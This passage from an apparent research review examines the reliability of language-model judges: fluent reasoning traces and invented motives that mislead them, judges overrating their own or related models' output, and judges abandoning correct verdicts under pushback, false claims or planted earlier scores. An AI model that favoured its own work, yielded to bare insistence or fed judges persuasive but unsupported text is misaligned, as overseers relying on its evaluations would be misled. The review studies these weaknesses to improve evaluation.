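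### Fluent reasoning traces

In *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, Tu, Ni and Bi (2026) had judges without an answer key mark the same answers with and without the candidate's reasoning trace. In the main experiment, Qwen3-8B answered 500 general-knowledge questions and got 23.2% right. The table converts the paper's figures, which are shares of all answers, into the judges' separate error rates on wrong and right answers.

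| Judge | Wrong answers passed, answer only | Wrong answers passed, with trace | Right answers failed, answer only | Right answers failed, with trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 50% | 86% | 16% | 4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 58% | 74% | 6% | 6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45% | 23% | 9% | 25% |
| GPT-4o | 30% | 29% | 11% | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29% | 8% | 9% | 44% |

Reading the trace made the weaker judges pass many more wrong answers. When asked who the girl is in the music video for Green Day's "21 Guns", Qwen3-8B named the wrong woman and described her in its trace as a fan of the band who knew one of the members. Weak judges accepted the answer after reading this. An invented motive works in much the same way, by surrounding an answer with details that fit together.

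DeepSeek-V3.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 caught more wrong answers when they saw the trace, but they also rejected more right ones. Claude's accuracy rose from 76% to 84%, mainly because most of the answers were wrong, so being stricter raised its score. If Claude made errors at the same rates when judging a candidate that was right 80% of the time, seeing the traces would lower its accuracy from about 87% to 63%. On a second set of questions, which require combining several facts, its accuracy fell from 85% to 78% with the traces.

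Better reasoning traces are more likely to mislead judges. When DeepSeek-V3.1 was the candidate, its traces led every judge, including the strong ones, to pass more answers. Tu and colleagues suggest that DeepSeek's reasoning looks sound even when it leads to a wrong answer.

To find out what the judges were responding to, the team added four true but irrelevant sentences to the traces, such as one about how long the Earth takes to orbit the Sun. The answers did not change, and 44.8% of them were correct. When the sentences came at the start of the trace, the share of traces that GPT-4o passed dropped from 48.6% to 18.4%, and the share that DeepSeek-V3.1 passed dropped from 24.4% to 1.0%. When they came at the end, GPT-4o still passed 39.2%. Irrelevant facts at the start may be a reason to distrust a trace, but these judges failed most of the correct answers. They were relying on the trace's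 coherence, and their verdicts changed without anyone arguing with them.

The judges had to give verdicts without reasoning first, so the results may not hold for newer models that reason before they answer. The questions also had short factual answers, and no comparable experiment in this literature varies the fluency of an explanation about someone's beliefs.

Scoring the form of the reasoning can still reward unsupported claims. Kim and Yang (2026), in *TRACE*, trained a small model to label each sentence of a reasoning trace by its role in the argument, such as claim, evidence or the link between them. Their score rewards good sequences, such as evidence followed by a claim. Across 39 sets of questions on academic subjects, mathematics and science, the score correlated with accuracy at 0.74. But "Alice moved the ball while Bob was away. So Bob suspects her of jealousy" is also evidence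 followed by a claim, even though the evidence doesn't support the suspicion.

### Justifications that convince without exposing errors

A candidate's explanation may be written for the reader, unlike a trace, and still not help the reader notice mistakes. Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, measured how well readers could tell right answers from wrong ones when they saw the justification. They sorted answers into four groups, according to whether the answer was right and whether readers had judged it correctly without the justification. The score is the average of the readers' accuracy in the four groups:

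score = (*a* + *b* + *c* + *d*) ÷ 4

Here *a* and *b* are a reader's accuracy on the two groups of wrong answers, and *c* and *d* are its accuracy on the two groups of right ones. Suppose a candidate is right 90% of the time and a reader accepts every answer. The reader's ordinary accuracy is 90%, but *a* and *b* are 0 and *c* and *d* are 1, so the score is 0.5, no better than guessing.

The team first compared people and judges on 40 competition mathematics problems. Nineteen students correctly judged 83.6% of answers shown without a justification and 80.9% of those shown with one. Each student judged eight answers in each condition, so the gap is about 4 answers out of 152 and may be due to chance. The results still suggest that justifications gave these students little help.

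Seeing the justification raised accuracy much more for the judges, GPT-4.1-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, from 55.0% to 84.8%. They reached 85.0% without it when they could reason briefly before answering, so the justification had mostly replaced work they could do themselves. This is a reason to have a judge marking an explanation of Bob's behaviour work out its own answer before it reads the candidate's.

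Zhu and colleagues then used these judges as readers to test whether more accurate candidates write more useful justifications. Across seven models and five sets of questions on mathematics and general knowledge, the most accurate candidates tended to score lowest on usefulness, because readers missed more of their errors. Stronger models make their mistakes on harder questions, which may partly explain the missed errors.

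Training a model to write answers like those that people prefer had a similar effect. After this stage of training, an 8-billion-parameter model called Tulu 3.1 made errors that were harder to catch. Readers' accuracy fell from 0.717 to 0.602 on the wrong answers that they had already misjudged without a justification. Zhu and colleagues think this training makes all answers more fluent and so removes the cues that would reveal the wrong ones.

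They also tried rewriting the justifications. Making them simpler, more formal or more structured did not consistently help, and neither did making the model sound uncertain when it had low confidence, but adding new information did. For mathematics, the team compared each answer with several alternative answers from the same model and pointed out where they disagreed, which raised the score by 0.02 to 0.08. This did not work reliably for factual questions, so the team split each justification into single claims and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 mark each one as correct, incorrect or not verifiable. Showing those marks in the text raised the score by 0.03 to 0.09.

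### Checking an answer claim by claim

A judge can use the same approach on an answer about someone's mind. It splits the answer into single claims, then looks for a passage that supports each one and quotes it. A claim without a supporting passage counts as unsupported, even if it is plausible. An example is the answer "In the box, where he last saw it. He wants to check on the ball because he suspects Alice is jealous."

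| Claim | Passage | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Bob last saw the ball in the box | "Alice puts a ball in a box while Bob watches. Bob leaves the room" | Supported |
| Bob will look in the box | The same passage | Supported by inference |
| Bob wants to check on the ball | "Bob comes back" | Unsupported, because the passage gives no reason for his return |
| Bob suspects that Alice is jealous | None | Unsupported |
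| His suspicion is why he wants to check | None | Unsupported |

A judge that gives one verdict on the whole answer may accept it because it contains the word "box". If the judge has to check each claim against a quotation from the story, it must assess the claim about jealousy separately. A program can also confirm that each quotation occurs in the story, which prevents the judge from inventing evidence. The coding scheme still has to specify how to mark the whole answer, including whether three unsupported claims out of five mean a fail, a deduction or a separate note.

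The method misses some errors even in fields where the evidence is clearer. In *VADE* (2026), a judge marked answers to finance and law questions item by item, using a reference analysis and the relevant evidence. It agreed with expert reviewers on 96.7% of the 632 items in 60 answers. That figure is high partly because most items were correct. The judge passed 13 of the 51 items that the reviewers failed, or about a quarter.

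Errors on single claims also add up over a whole answer, even when they are rare. In the same test, an answer passed only if every item passed, and agreement on whole answers was 81.7%. If a judge is right about 97% of claims and its errors are independent, it will mark all the claims in a ten-claim answer correctly only about 74% of the time.

Claims about minds are harder to judge because legitimate inferences go beyond the text. No passage states that Bob will look in the box. Inferring this from the quotation requires the unstated assumption that people expect things to stay where they last saw them. A judge that accepts only claims stated outright will therefore reject the correct answer. A judge that also allows unstated assumptions can accept it, but may also accept the claim that Alice meant to trick Bob. An answer could support that claim by quoting the sentence in which she moves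 the ball after he leaves and assuming that people who wait until someone has gone have something to hide.

This is easier to check when the judge writes out the assumption, because a person can then see that the one about Bob is much safer than the one about Alice. But such links are hard to judge. When Kim and Yang compared their model's labels with those of three researchers, the model did worst on sentences that link evidence to a claim, with an F1 of 0.55, compared with 0.82 for sentences that express uncertainty. They attribute this to the fact that the links are often implicit. An answer about minds may not state the link at all, in which case splitting the answer into sentences will not reveal it.

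Quotations also can't show which of several supported reasons is right. A judge could quote a passage to support the answer that the ferryman helped discreetly or the answer that he kept up the immersion, but only the first counts as correct under the coding scheme.

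## When judges favour their own or related models' output

Gemini 3.1 Pro marked its own reasoning traces in the word game about professions, and three models checked their own records of the search dialogues. These marks could be skewed by *self-preference*, a judge's tendency to rate its own output, or that of related models, higher than its quality warrants. Some judges do have this bias, but early studies overstated it because they counted ordinary marking errors as favouritism. In the largest recheck, about 90% of the measured effect was error of this kind. The clearest remaining case is GPT-5, which overrated its own code and medical advice in tests from 2026. The only known check on a theory-of-mind task found no self-preference in GPT-4o, but the check was too small to rule it out.

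### Separating bias from better answers

A judge that prefers its own answers may be right, because they may be better. To tell the difference, researchers need a trusted score for each output, which can come from human experts, a program or a panel of unrelated models. Self-preference is then:

(judge's score for its own output − trusted score for that output) − (judge's score for other models' output − trusted score for that output)

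The first bracket measures how far the judge overrates itself. Subtracting the second removes any leniency that it shows to everyone.

Suppose a judge marks 100 of its own explanations of where Bob will look and 100 by another model, and human experts mark the same answers. The judge passes every correct answer and some wrong ones.

| | Judge's own answers | Other model's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Correct according to the experts | 80 | 60 |
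| Passed by the judge | 90 | 68 |
| Judge's total minus experts' total | 10 | 8 |
| Wrong answers that the judge passed | 10 of 20 (50%) | 8 of 40 (20%) |

The judge's pass rate is 22 percentage points higher for its own answers than for other models' answers. The experts' verdicts justify 20 of those points, which leaves 2 points of self-preference.

That result is small because the judge had few wrong answers of its own to pass. It passed half of them, but only a fifth of the other model's wrong answers. If it had passed half of the other model's too, the formula would have given 10 − 20 = −10, which looks like bias against itself even though the judge treated both models alike. For pass-or-fail marking, it is therefore better to compare the rates at which the judge passes each model's wrong answers. Here the ratio is 50% ÷ 20% = 2.5, where 1 would mean no self-preference.

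### Proposed causes

In 2024, Arjun Panickssery, Samuel Bowman and Shi Feng proposed that judges favour their own text because they recognise it. They found that the better a model was at recognising its own output, the more strongly it preferred that output, according to *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026). Also in 2024, Koki Wataoka, Tsubasa Takahashi and Ryokan Ri suggested a simpler cause, that judges favour familiar text. They measured familiarity by perplexity, or how unexpected a text is to a model. A model's own writing tends to have low perplexity for it, so it could favour that writing even with nothing to indicate who wrote it. It would also favour text from other models that write similarly.

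Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested the recognition and familiarity theories on nine judges. They asked each judge whether it had written a given output and compared its error rates on failed programming tests. Judges wrongly passed their own code 1.88 times as often as other models' code when they recognised it as theirs, and 0.72 times as often when they did not. This fits the recognition theory, but a judge may also guess that code is its own because the code looks right. Familiarity explained less, as the ratio on programming was still 1.48 even among the outputs that each judge found least surprising.

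A third cause is that developers often train new models on text written by existing ones. *Preference Leakage* (2025) reports that judges favour these "student" models when the judge is related to the model that wrote the training text. The judge and that model can be the same, one can inherit from the other, or they can belong to the same family. For example, a developer might have GPT-5 write thousands of explanations of stories like Bob's, train a small Llama model on them, and then use GPT-5 to mark the Llama model's answers. The connection is easy to miss because the candidate and the judge have different names and makers.

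### How large the bias is

Estimates of self-preference differ mainly because researchers compare the judge with different baselines. In *Beyond the Surface* (2025), Chen, Wang and colleagues measured how much more often a judge chose its own response over another model's than a panel of three unrelated models did. Qwen2.5-72B preferred its own responses to those of Llama 3.1 70B in 52.3% of cases, but the panel preferred Qwen's in 54.5%, so Qwen if anything underrated itself. Comparing Qwen with Llama instead would suggest self-preference, because Llama preferred Qwen's responses in only 50.0% of cases. The smaller Qwen2.5-0.5B chose its own responses 41.7 percentage points more often than the panel did. From results like these, Chen and colleagues concluded that larger judges are less biased.

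The panel is an imperfect standard. On 100 pairs of responses, the panel favoured one model 66% of the time and the human annotators favoured it 63% of the time, but they agreed on only 74 of the pairs, which gives a Cohen's kappa of about 0.43. A gap of two or three points between a judge and the panel could easily come from the panel's own errors.

A bigger problem is that a weak judge can get a high self-preference score without favouring any model. If it cannot tell which of two responses is better, it will pick its own about half the time. If the panel picks the judge's response only 8% of the time, the judge's score will be 42 points, the difference between the two rates.

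Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) controlled for this in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*. They took questions on which the judge's own answer was worse than a rival's and measured the probability that the judge would choose its own. They then replaced the judge's answer with a third model's answer, also worse than the rival's, and measured the probability that the judge would choose the replacement. They counted only the difference between the two probabilities as self-preference. The table shows their results for Qwen2.5 judges on the responses that Chen and colleagues had collected for general instructions. The middle column is the first minus the last.

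| Size of judge (parameters) | Chose its own worse answer | Chose a third model's worse answer | Difference, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 49.8% | 50.0% | −0.2 |
| 1.5 billion | 48.7% | 49.1% | −0.4 |
| 3 billion | 41.4% | 43.7% | −2.3 |
| 7 billion | 37.6% | 32.7% | 4.9 |
| 14 billion | 24.9% | 15.7% | 9.2 |
| 32 billion | 22.3% | 10.4% | 11.9 |

The smallest judge did no better than chance, regardless of which model wrote the worse answer. Larger judges made fewer mistakes overall, but a larger share of those mistakes favoured their own answers. In these data, self-preference grows with model size, the opposite of what Chen and colleagues concluded.

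Roytburg and colleagues repeated four earlier studies in this way, with 16 models and nine sets of questions. On average, the control accounted for 89.6% of the measured self-preference, and only 51% of the earlier findings stayed statistically significant. On news summaries, the task Panickssery and colleagues used, GPT-4 was about 20 points less likely to choose its own worse summary than a third model's. But on academic multiple-choice questions, Llama 3.3 70B still favoured its own wrong answers by 23 points. The study shows that most of the earlier effect was marking error, but it doesn't rule out self-preference. Most of its judges were older models, such as Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and GPT-4.

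A judge might also favour its own wrong answer only because it still rates that answer as correct, in which case it would accept the same mistake from any other model. To test this, Roytburg and colleagues repeated the comparison using only answers from a third model that contained the same mistake as the judge's. The results were similar but less certain.

Pombal and colleagues tested newer judges, which marked single pass-or-fail criteria instead of choosing between answers. Twelve judges marked output from all twelve models, and a program determined the correct verdicts. The researchers compared error rates as in the worked example. On simple instructions such as "no commas", the ratios were mostly slightly above 1, and the difference was statistically significant for just two judges. On programming tests, the ratio was 20 for GPT-5, 6.0 for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, 1.8 for Claude Sonnet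 4.5 and 0.8 for Qwen 3 235B. GPT-5 marked 97% of the programming tests correctly, so its ratio of 20 probably comes from dividing by a very low error rate on other models' code.

GPT-5's failures might be harder to spot than those of weaker models. To test this, the team grouped outputs by how hard the judges found them to mark. GPT-5's ratio was between 7 and 15 in three of the four groups and 0 in the easiest.

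The result also held on medical advice, where a majority vote of five judges served as the trusted verdict. GPT-5 overrated its own advice by 4.6 points out of 100, relative to its treatment of the other models. On criteria that both GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had failed, GPT-5 wrongly passed itself 1.46 times as often as it passed Claude. This check closely resembles the control that Roytburg and colleagues used, so marking error is unlikely to explain GPT-5's bias. However, both Llama judges and Claude Haiku 4.5 were stricter with their own advice than with that of unrelated models.

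Two other studies from 2026 found no general self-preference, but they gave models a different task. *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision* (Guey and Bougault, 2026) tested whether models would accept corrections to their own drafts. Each draft broke an instruction, for example to write in capitals, and a program had confirmed that the correction worked. A model from another family also decided whether to accept each correction. Across 85 drafts by four smaller models, including GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, the models that wrote the drafts rejected 15.3% of good corrections and the other models rejected 20.4%. The difference of −5.1 percentage points has an uncertainty range of −12.9 to +2.7.

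The result may have more to do with how strict the outsiders were than with how authors treat their own drafts, although that range, taken alone, seems to rule out all but a small bias by authors. The outsiders' rejection rate varied from 8.8% to 43.6% depending on whose drafts they were reading, while the authors' stayed between 13.7% and 17.5%. Guey and Bougault say they cannot exclude effects smaller than about 13 points. The finding does not contradict the one about GPT-5's marking, because a model could accept a correction to its draft and still give the uncorrected draft too high a mark.

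Chae and colleagues removed writing style from the comparison. Ten models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, each picked 20 story elements from a list of 200 ready-made sentences, then rated one another's selections from 1 to 7. Seven of the ten gave their own selections higher average scores than other models' selections. Kimi K2.6 had the largest gap, 1.09 points, but most of the other judges also rated Kimi's selections highly. After the team adjusted for the quality of the selections and the strictness of each judge, and left out two judges that gave nearly everything the same scores, average self-preference fell to 0.003 points.

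The average near zero may hide biases that cancelled out, because the effect varied by about half a point (one standard deviation) when the team let it differ between judges. Still, the result shows that models have no general tendency to prefer their own choices when the wording is the same for all of them. It is uncertain whether this applies to free-text explanations, which carry a model's style.

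### Remedies and their measured effects

The easiest remedy is not to tell the judge who wrote the output. In a second experiment, Chae and colleagues labelled selections of similar quality as either "your own selection" or the work of "another language model", sometimes falsely. On a seven-point scale, selections labelled as the judge's own averaged 4.9 and those labelled as another model's averaged 4.5, regardless of who had made them. All ten judges gave higher scores to selections labelled as their own.

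Removing the label leaves clues in the writing. In *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, Mahbub and Feng (2026) tried to disguise these clues by replacing words with synonyms. They found that replacing as few as two words made judges worse at recognising their own answers and less likely to choose their own wrong answers. But self-preference came back when more of the differences in style were removed. The researchers suggest that judges recognise and favour their own output by its meaning as well as its wording.

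Chen and colleagues also had DeepSeek-V3 rewrite both responses in the same lively style. Llama 3.1 8B's score fell from 18.7 to 7.2 points, and the 70B version's fell from 3.3 to 1.4. These scores include errors unrelated to authorship, so they don't show how much self-preference the rewriting removed. Rewriting is also risky for answers about beliefs, where one changed word can reverse the meaning.

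A judge from a different family avoids self-preference, provided it has no hidden connection to the candidates through training data. The family matters because judges may favour related models too. When other OpenAI models failed programming tests, GPT-5 wrongly marked them as passing about 12 times as often as it did for unrelated models. But an outside judge can have biases of its own. On medical advice, Gemma 3 12B underrated GPT-5 by 8.1 points relative to its treatment of other models, a larger error than GPT-5's 4.6-point error in its own favour.

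Panels of judges reduce the influence of any one model. Pombal and colleagues took a majority vote of five judges from different families and measured how much the panel favoured each member's output.

| Member | Task | Ratio when the member judges alone | Ratio when the panel judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Programming | 20.15 | 4.18 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Programming | 1.78 | 1.29 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Programming | 1.34 | 0.48 |
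| GPT-5 | Simple instructions | 1.47 | 1.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Simple instructions | 0.98 | 0.99 |

The panel helped a lot on programming but still passed GPT-5's failures about four times as often as those of unrelated models. On simple instructions, no member's change was statistically significant. One reason the panel didn't help more is that the judges tended to make the same mistakes, which voting cannot cancel out.

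Pombal and colleagues find that panels with more accurate members have more self-preference, measured as the members' average when each judges alone. This does not support their conclusion that choosing accurate judges is the main way to make a panel less biased. An accurate judge may still be worth including for other reasons.

Having the judge reason for longer doesn't reliably reduce self-preference either. On simple instructions, GPT-5's ratio was 1.71 at low reasoning effort and 1.60 at high, a difference well within the margin of error. Roytburg and colleagues found that step-by-step reasoning reduced self-preference in some models but increased it in others, including several Qwen models.

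### The one check on a theory-of-mind task

Yadav, Lan and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of Theory of Mind and Prosocial Beliefs on Steering Human-Aligned Behaviors*, had models play a bargaining game in which one player proposes how to split $10 and the other accepts or rejects, for up to five rounds. They told each player to be greedy, fair or selfless. In the part of the study that the researchers checked, before acting, players wrote down their own beliefs, desires and intentions, the other player's, or both.

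GPT-4o then judged 162 samples of this reasoning, 54 each from GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 70B and a version of DeepSeek R1. It decided whether the reasoning matched the player's action and whether it suited the assigned character. Three of the researchers marked the same samples. An appendix analysis tests whether GPT-4o was more lenient with its own reasoning. The table combines the verdicts from the four checks, for a total of 216 per model.

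| Author of the reasoning | Judge passed, most humans failed | Judge failed, most humans passed | Judge contradicted all three humans, direction not reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 13 | 17 | 13 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 25 | 0 | 18 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 22 | 3 | 11 |

GPT-4o was too strict more often, and too lenient less often, when judging its own reasoning than when judging the other models', which is the reverse of self-preference. Yadav and colleagues call the evidence suggestive, and there are several reasons not to rely on it.

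The first column counts lenient errors without dividing them by the number of answers that deserved to fail. People gave GPT-4o's reasoning the highest marks, so the judge had fewer chances to pass it wrongly, as with the judge's own answers in the worked example. The last column could also change the result, because GPT-4o's total would double to 26 if all 13 of those verdicts on its reasoning were lenient. The counts are uncertain, since the disagreements here add up to 122 while another table in the paper lists 88. The human markers also often disagreed about whether reasoning suited the assigned character, so their majority verdict is a weak standard.

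GPT-4o's more obvious fault was passing muddled reasoning if the rules allowed the final action. In one type of case, a player told to be selfless accepted an offer and explained this only by the other player's intentions. The human markers failed the explanation because it left out the player's own selfless wishes, but GPT-4o often passed it. The researchers think this fault explains GPT-4o's disagreements with the human markers better than self-preference does.

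Nobody has tested where self-preference is stronger or weaker on theory-of-mind tasks, but evidence from other fields suggests where it might be. It is probably strongest on questions about motives. In the medical tests, judges showed more self-preference on criteria about communication than on criteria about accuracy, and explaining why someone was grateful to a ferryman is more like communication. Self-preference also grew with the length of the output on both medical advice and programming, so a paragraph about Bob's motives may produce more of it than a sentence. It should be weakest on the standard false-belief question, because an answer like "In the box" has almost no style to recognise and can be checked against an answer key. Current models also seldom get this question wrong, so a judge has few wrong answers of its own to mark as correct.

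Invented motives could be a particular problem, because a model that invents a suspicion, such as Bob thinking Alice is jealous, may judge it reasonable when it marks the answer. Roytburg and colleagues' control could show whether this is self-preference. The judge would mark its own answer and another model's answer containing the same invented suspicion, without being told who wrote either. If it passed both equally often, the problem would be how it reads the story, so hiding the author or disguising the style would not help.

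## When judges give way to pressure or suggestion

A judge that correctly fails an answer may pass it when somebody objects. *Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to move towards a view someone else expresses, regardless of its merit. Most research on it concerns chatbots that answer questions, but two studies bear directly on judging. One, from September 2025, found that most models accept a counterargument more often when it comes as a reply to their own answer than when they compare the two answers side by side. The other, from August 2026, found that nine recent models often dropped their verdicts on difficult items when challenged. Neither study used theory-of-mind items. Other evidence suggests that models seldom give way on claims they can easily check, so verdicts about a character's motives are probably at more risk than verdicts about where the character will look for an object.

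### Where the pressure comes from

Suppose a judge fails the answer "In the box, because the ball is still there". The candidate's developer might reply that the answer deserves a pass. Or the prompt might have revealed the desired verdict from the start, for example by mentioning that an earlier judge passed the answer. The answer could also include the claim that any psychologist would agree with it.

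An answer key specifies what a correct answer contains, not which verdict to give, so it isn't a hint of this kind. But a prompt can contain an unintended hint, such as the profession labels shown to the judge in the word game.

Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, tested something similar to an answer that includes claims about its own quality. Six older models chose between two answers, each followed by an invented label, and then chose again with the labels swapped. When the labels dated one answer to 1950 and the other to 2025, swapping them changed how often GPT-4o picked the first answer by 30 percentage points on factual questions. For Claude 3 Haiku, the change was 71 points on creative writing. The judges' explanations rarely mentioned the dates, and GPT-4o's never did, so reading them would not have revealed the problem. Persuasive reasoning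 inside an answer can also sway a judge, and *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) reports that ordinary plausible explanations do so about as much as deliberate persuasion.

### Changing a verdict for a good reason

A judge should change its verdict when given a good reason. Suppose it failed an answer for saying that Bob saw the ball go into the box. If the developer quotes the sentence in which Bob watches, the judge should reverse its verdict. If the developer only insists that the answer is right, the judge has learned nothing new about the answer. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, distinguish justified changes from giving way by the support available at the time, not by the outcome. A judge that reverses its verdict because of bare insistence has therefore given way, even if the new verdict is right.

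Their experiments suggest that models do not yield mainly to please the user. They gave two GPT-5.6 models and two Claude 5 models academic multiple-choice questions, and included a claim in the prompt that favoured a wrong option. The models followed the claim more often when it was attributed to an apparently credible source, such as an expert, than when it came from the user. Telling a model that only an independent marker, not the user, would see its answer made little difference. A judge with no user to please may therefore still follow an opinion in its prompt.

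A judge that never gives way may be ignoring corrections, so a test of sycophancy should include some correct challenges. In a further test, half of the suggestions were correct. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 adopted it 78% of the time. When a credible source made the suggestion, the rates were 27% and 98%. Telling models not to defer to the user also made them less willing to accept the credible source's suggestion.

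### The same argument in two settings

Kim and Khashabi (2025), in *Challenging the Evaluator*, sampled 300 questions from each of five multiple-choice tests covering common sense, logic, medicine and academic subjects. Eight models answered them with step-by-step reasoning. For each model, the researchers picked questions on which it disagreed with another model and exactly one of the two was right. They chose the questions so that each of the two was right about half the time.

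The researchers then presented the other model's full reasoning in two ways. In the follow-up version, they sent it in a second message after the model had given its own answer. In the side-by-side version, they put the question and both answers in a single prompt and asked the model to choose the more accurate answer. They measured how often the model ended up with the other answer, separately for cases where its original answer was right and where it was wrong.

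| Model | Right answers abandoned, follow-up | Right answers abandoned, side by side | Wrong answers corrected, follow-up | Wrong answers corrected, side by side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 27.5% | 22.3% | 45.6% | 41.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 23.5% | 13.4% | 49.0% | 39.7% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 20.8% | 16.3% | 48.1% | 39.7% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 66.5% | 56.1% | 80.3% | 73.6% |
| GPT-4o mini | 26.8% | 35.7% | 46.6% | 54.5% |
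| Llama 3.3 70B | 80.3% | 43.4% | 91.6% | 69.7% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 49.6% | 25.7% | 80.6% | 55.6% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 66.7% | 35.5% | 89.1% | 71.3% |
| Mean | 45.2% | 31.1% | 66.4% | 55.7% |

Seven of the eight models accepted the other answer more often when it came as a follow-up, although the difference for DeepSeek V3 was not statistically significant. GPT-4o mini accepted it less often. The follow-up only asked the model to weigh the new reasoning together with its own earlier analysis. The gap may therefore come partly from the order of the arguments or from the request to reconsider, and not only from deference to a person.

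Every model gave up wrong answers more readily than right ones, so the quality of the arguments had some influence. Whether a challenge helps depends on how often the judge was right to begin with. At the mean rates of switching, a judge that starts with 50% accuracy would rise to 61% with a follow-up and 62% side by side. But a judge that starts with 90% accuracy and meets an opposing argument on every item would drop to 56% with follow-ups and 68% side by side. Real losses would probably be smaller, because these rates come from questions on which models disagreed.

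Tone mattered as much as reasoning. A neutrally worded message containing only the other answer changed the model's answer 24.1% of the time, and one with full reasoning changed it 56.1% of the time. A blunt statement of what the answer should be, with no reasoning, changed it 84.5% of the time, and changed 75.7% of the answers that had been right. The neutral messages also included a reminder to use the earlier analysis, which may explain part of the difference.

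### Nine judges under repeated challenge

*Jagged Judges* (2026), a study from Meta, tested models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI as judges. The models judged whether texts were harmful, toxic or written by AI, and whether answers to political questions hedged or refused. They made each kind of judgment both as a two-way verdict and on a five-point scale, for a total of 14 tasks. The researchers recorded a first verdict without pressure, then counted later changes from it, including changes on the five-point scale only if they were at least two points.

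To measure ordinary instability, the researchers repeated the same prompt, inserted a random string that they told the judge to ignore, and swapped the order of two opposing arguments. Verdicts changed in 2% to 9% of cases, depending on the judge. Users can often expect at least this much instability, because the researchers did not test reworded prompts, which could have a larger effect.

They then challenged the verdicts for up to ten turns. Most challenges followed a script, but in one version another model read the conversation and adapted each new argument to it.

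| Challenge | Two-way verdicts changed after one challenge | Five-point scores changed after one challenge | Changed over ten turns, lowest to highest task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild doubt | 14.0% | 0.5% | 10% to 45% |
| Counterargument | 19.4% | 5.8% | 2% to 44% |
| Appeal to an expert | 21.5% | 6.2% | 4% to 47% |
| False claim that other reviewers disagree | 32.3% | 22.0% | 19% to 71% |
| Mixture of the above | 21.7% | 8.5% | 16% to 64% |
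| Adaptive persuader | 30.5% | 10.2% | 62% to 91% |

The study's summary reports that scripted pushback changed 25% to 71% of verdicts. That range matches only the two-way verdicts in the table's row for the false claim about other reviewers. Milder scripts changed far fewer verdicts on some tasks. The 62% to 91% figures are also high partly because they count a verdict as changed if any of three persuaders succeeded. On average, a single persuader had changed about half of the verdicts by the tenth turn.

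A judge that gives consistent verdicts when asked again may still change them when challenged. Claude 4.6 Opus was the most consistent judge without pressure but kept only 51% of its verdicts on average across the six kinds of challenge. The reasoning version of Grok-4.1 was the least consistent without pressure but kept 81%, the most of any judge. Reasoning may partly explain why some judges kept more of their verdicts. The three that kept the most, Grok-4.1 with reasoning and two Gemini 3 models, were the only ones run with reasoning switched on. Grok-4.1 without reasoning kept 65%.

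### Corrective and corrupting changes

Five of the six item collections came with trusted labels. The researchers called a change of verdict *corrective* if it moved towards the label and *corrupting* if it moved away. Between 56% and 63% of changes were corrupting under the scripted challenges, and 70% were under the adaptive persuader.

These shares show that pressure made the verdicts less accurate, but not that the judges ignored the merits. A judge that is usually right has more right verdicts than wrong ones to abandon. Suppose it gets 75 of 100 verdicts right, then abandons 20% of the right ones and 40% of the wrong ones. It makes 15 corrupting changes and 10 corrective ones, so 60% of its changes are corrupting and its accuracy drops from 75% to 70%, even though it was twice as likely to abandon a wrong verdict as a right one. Comparing how often judges abandon right and wrong verdicts,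 as Kim and Khashabi did, is more informative.

The rates also don't represent ordinary marking, because the researchers looked for items on which judges would be uncertain. When they repeated the test on 100 random items from one collection about harmful content, the false claim about other reviewers changed 16.3% of verdicts instead of 29.0%, and the other scripted challenges also had less effect. The adaptive persuader was about as effective as before, at 70.3% compared with 69.7%.

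### Earlier scores in the prompt

A judge can also pick up a suggestion without any conversation. Developers often have a model revise an answer until it passes, and the judge's prompt for each round may include the previous score. Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, gave eight judges 20 answers of decent quality to score from 0 to 5. In one condition, the prompt described the answer as a revision and included a made-up earlier score below the pass mark of 4.

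Seven of the eight judges then gave lower scores. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's scores fell by 0.71 points on average, and the share of answers it accepted fell by 22 percentage points. The smallest effects were close to zero. The prompt gave an attempt number as well as a score, so the score may not have caused the whole shift.

The same team tested GPT-4.1 on real business messages that people had sorted into three categories. On messages that an earlier system had classified correctly, the team inserted a wrong earlier label, and GPT-4.1 changed 17 of its 167 correct verdicts (10%) to match it. On messages that the earlier system had got wrong, GPT-4.1 corrected 21.6% of the errors when it did not see the system's label and 11.3% when it did. When one judge checks another's marks, it will therefore catch fewer mistakes if it sees the first verdict.

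### Verdicts about beliefs and motives

No published experiment appears to have challenged a judge's verdicts on theory-of-mind answers. The best guide to what would happen is a study of which claims models give up under pressure. Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Sycophancy Score*, asked eight models 200 questions and then pushed a particular answer for three turns. Without reasoning switched on, the models adopted it at very different rates:

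- 1.3% on plain facts;
- 6.4% on logic puzzles in which one clue rules out the pushed answer;
- 29.7% on puzzles in which it takes at least four clues;
- 8.0% on quantities that nobody can know;
- 77.0% on the user's personal choices.

On hard puzzles, models gave way mostly when they had no answer of their own. They did so in 35.5% of conversations about puzzles they could not solve, compared with 3.5% of conversations about puzzles they could solve. Neither of the two models tested with reasoning at its maximum gave way on any reasoning question.

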